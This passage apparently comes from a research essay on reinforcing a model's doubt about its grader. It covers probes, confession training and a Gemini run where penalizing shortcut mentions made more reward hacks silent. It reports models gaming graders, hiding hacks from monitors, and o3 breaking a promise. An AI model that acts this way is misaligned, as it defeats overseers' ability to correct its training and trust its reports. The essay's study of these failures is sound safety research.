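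The two experiments on invented facts also differed in whether another reward worked against the probe. Goodfire's probes faced no opposing incentive. In Wong and colleagues' biography experiment, the main reward increased with detail, so the model earned more whenever it got a false claim past the probe, and the probe had little effect. The opposing reward isn't the only possible cause, because their probe also read the model as training changed it and generalized poorly, missing about 70 percent of the hacks that emerged during training.

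Training on doubt would always resemble the case of the biographies. Doubt is high exactly when the proxy reward and the intended reward disagree, so training on it means working against the proxy in those cases. Wu and Tang show that this can succeed for 200 steps with a simple hack. It's unclear how much longer it would work, because they did not measure drift during their intervention. Wong and colleagues did measure drift in their coding environment, where they trained for twice as long.

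### Training a model to report its own shortcuts

A developer can also ask the model to assess its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its answer with a confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its undeserved reward and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

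Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, so if the model broke its instructions in 20 percent of them, it would have failed to confess about a fifth of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions about how many words each sentence should have, but the rewards came from a weak judge that counted badly. The model learned to score well with the judge without following the instructions, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly every failure.

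*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing probabilities. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard task but a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, hacking earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest confession can point to exactly what the model did wrong, which the judge can easily check. If honest confessions convince the judge more than half the time, they earn more reward than false denials. The judge doesn't need labels of what really happened, so developers could use the method in every training environment.

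The argument depends on misbehavior being easy to demonstrate. If the only problem with an answer is a step the model couldn't justify, denying any problem may be as convincing as admitting it, and a more capable model will be better at predicting which denials succeed. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly only the questions included in the report format.

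Confessions also concern whether the model followed its instructions, which can differ from whether its score is right. A model that meets a faulty test and writes a correct program has nothing to confess. To train reports of doubt, a developer could ask for the probability q that the grader's verdict is wrong, audit some of the episodes, and give the report a reward of

−(q − y)²

where y is 1 if the audit finds the verdict wrong and 0 otherwise. This rule makes honesty the best strategy. If the true chance is 26 percent, a report of 0.26 costs 0.19 on average, while a report of 0 costs 0.26 and a report of 1 costs 0.74. A reward for simply mentioning doubt would instead teach the model to express it everywhere.

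When a model writes a confession about its own answer, it can still draw on the activations from that answer, so the confession might express doubt that never appeared in its reasoning. Barak and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested comparing models' confessions about their own work with confessions about another model's work, but had not run the comparison.

### A penalty that reached the model's written reasoning

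*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the answer's reward did depend on what the model disclosed, because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.

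If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty mostly removed the evidence of the hacks without stopping them.

In a comparison run, Google hid the model's reasoning from whatever assigned the penalty. The model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training.

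Confessions became more informative under training in the confession experiments, where an admission could only increase the model's total reward. In Google's run, an admission could reduce the reward, and the written reasoning became less informative. Penalizing doubt in the activations would recreate the conditions of Google's run, except that the result would be in the activations, where nobody can read it directly.

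### The case for reinforcing doubt

The argument in favor needs five premises:

1. The model sometimes has evidence that its score is wrong which the grader lacks.
2. Developers can read that evidence from the activations or from a report.
3. Acting on it brings training closer to the intended reward, even though the readings contain errors.
4. The readings stay accurate while training acts on them.
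5. A model trained in this way behaves better when it meets a new faulty grader.

There is good evidence that models have information about when their grader is wrong, since their activations often indicate whether their answers are correct and they can explain how an exploit passes a test. This information won't cover errors that the model shares with its grader. The evidence that developers can read it is weaker, because no published probe has passed the four tests for a representation of doubt. A developer could begin with correctness probes and the grader's verdicts, which together provide most of the information needed to doubt a passing grade.

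Errors in the readings matter less for training than for monitoring. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs, only 15 percent of the detector's alarms were real, but dropping every flagged run would remove 90 of the 100 hacks and only 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, or 5 percent. This is why Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors despite their false alarms. Errors are a bigger problem when they follow a pattern. If the detector consistently misses certain kinds of hacks, the ten that remain will all be of those kinds, and the optimizer will keep reinforcing them.

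#### The signal may come loose from its meaning

The most serious objection is to the fourth premise, for which the evidence is mostly negative. Training on a probe's score changed the activations in Wong and colleagues' experiments and the text in Yeung and Ramaswamy's. In both cases, the score no longer measured what it had measured before training.

One reply is to use the signal in ways that are less likely to make it drift. Screening caused no drift, and with a frozen copy, the agent can't earn reward through drift. Developers could also keep a second monitor out of training to check whether the first still works, but training against the first can make the second less accurate too. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language model judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percent on the first three seeds, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent.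 Deliberately breaking some graders, as suggested earlier for measuring drift, would be a better check.

#### A model could distrust sound rewards that it dislikes

If training discounts rewards that a model represents as unreliable, the model's confidence in its grader determines how much it learns. Suppose a grader gives 1 to an answer that follows a safety rule and 0 to an answer that ignores it. If these two answers form a group, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the model represents this grader as mistaken, discounting reduces the reward of 1 to 0. Both advantages are then zero, so training no longer teaches the rule.

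No experiment has shown a model doing this. But the problem can arise even when a model doesn't dislike a rule, since the models in Nik Khah's game often called an honest source a liar when they had nothing at stake. Reinforcing doubt could make such mistakes permanent by removing the feedback that would correct them.

The best safeguard against misplaced doubt is to use the model's doubt to choose which episodes people audit, rather than to adjust the reward directly. When the signal shows high doubt, people would audit the episode and set the reward based on what they find. A sound grader would then keep its full effect even if the model distrusted it, though some audits would be wasted. Developers could also exempt graders they have checked by hand from this process, including those for safety rules.

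#### Better models of the grader also serve hacking

To estimate whether a score will be wrong, a model has to predict both what the grader will accept and what is correct. It can use the same predictions to identify where an exploit would succeed. The experiments so far give little reason to assume that noticing a fault leads to honesty. Qwen kept cheating on tests it had correctly described as contradictory, and the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise after recalling that OpenAI's leadership would disapprove.

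Defenders can answer that models acquire this knowledge in ordinary training anyway whenever the grader has a weakness, and that better rewards don't remove it. After Beigi and colleagues switched a model to complete tests, it mostly stopped hacking but could still explain the exploits. If a model will have the knowledge regardless, it is better for the model to report it. This argument supports rewarding reports but not rewarding the activation, which would strengthen the knowledge without favoring any particular use of it.

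Whether rewarding accurate reports makes hacking more or less common remains an empirical question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements could help test arguments like these. Researchers could test the question directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewarding only one for reporting doubt. They would then move both to a grader with an unfamiliar fault and compare how soon each begins to exploit the fault and how often each reports it.
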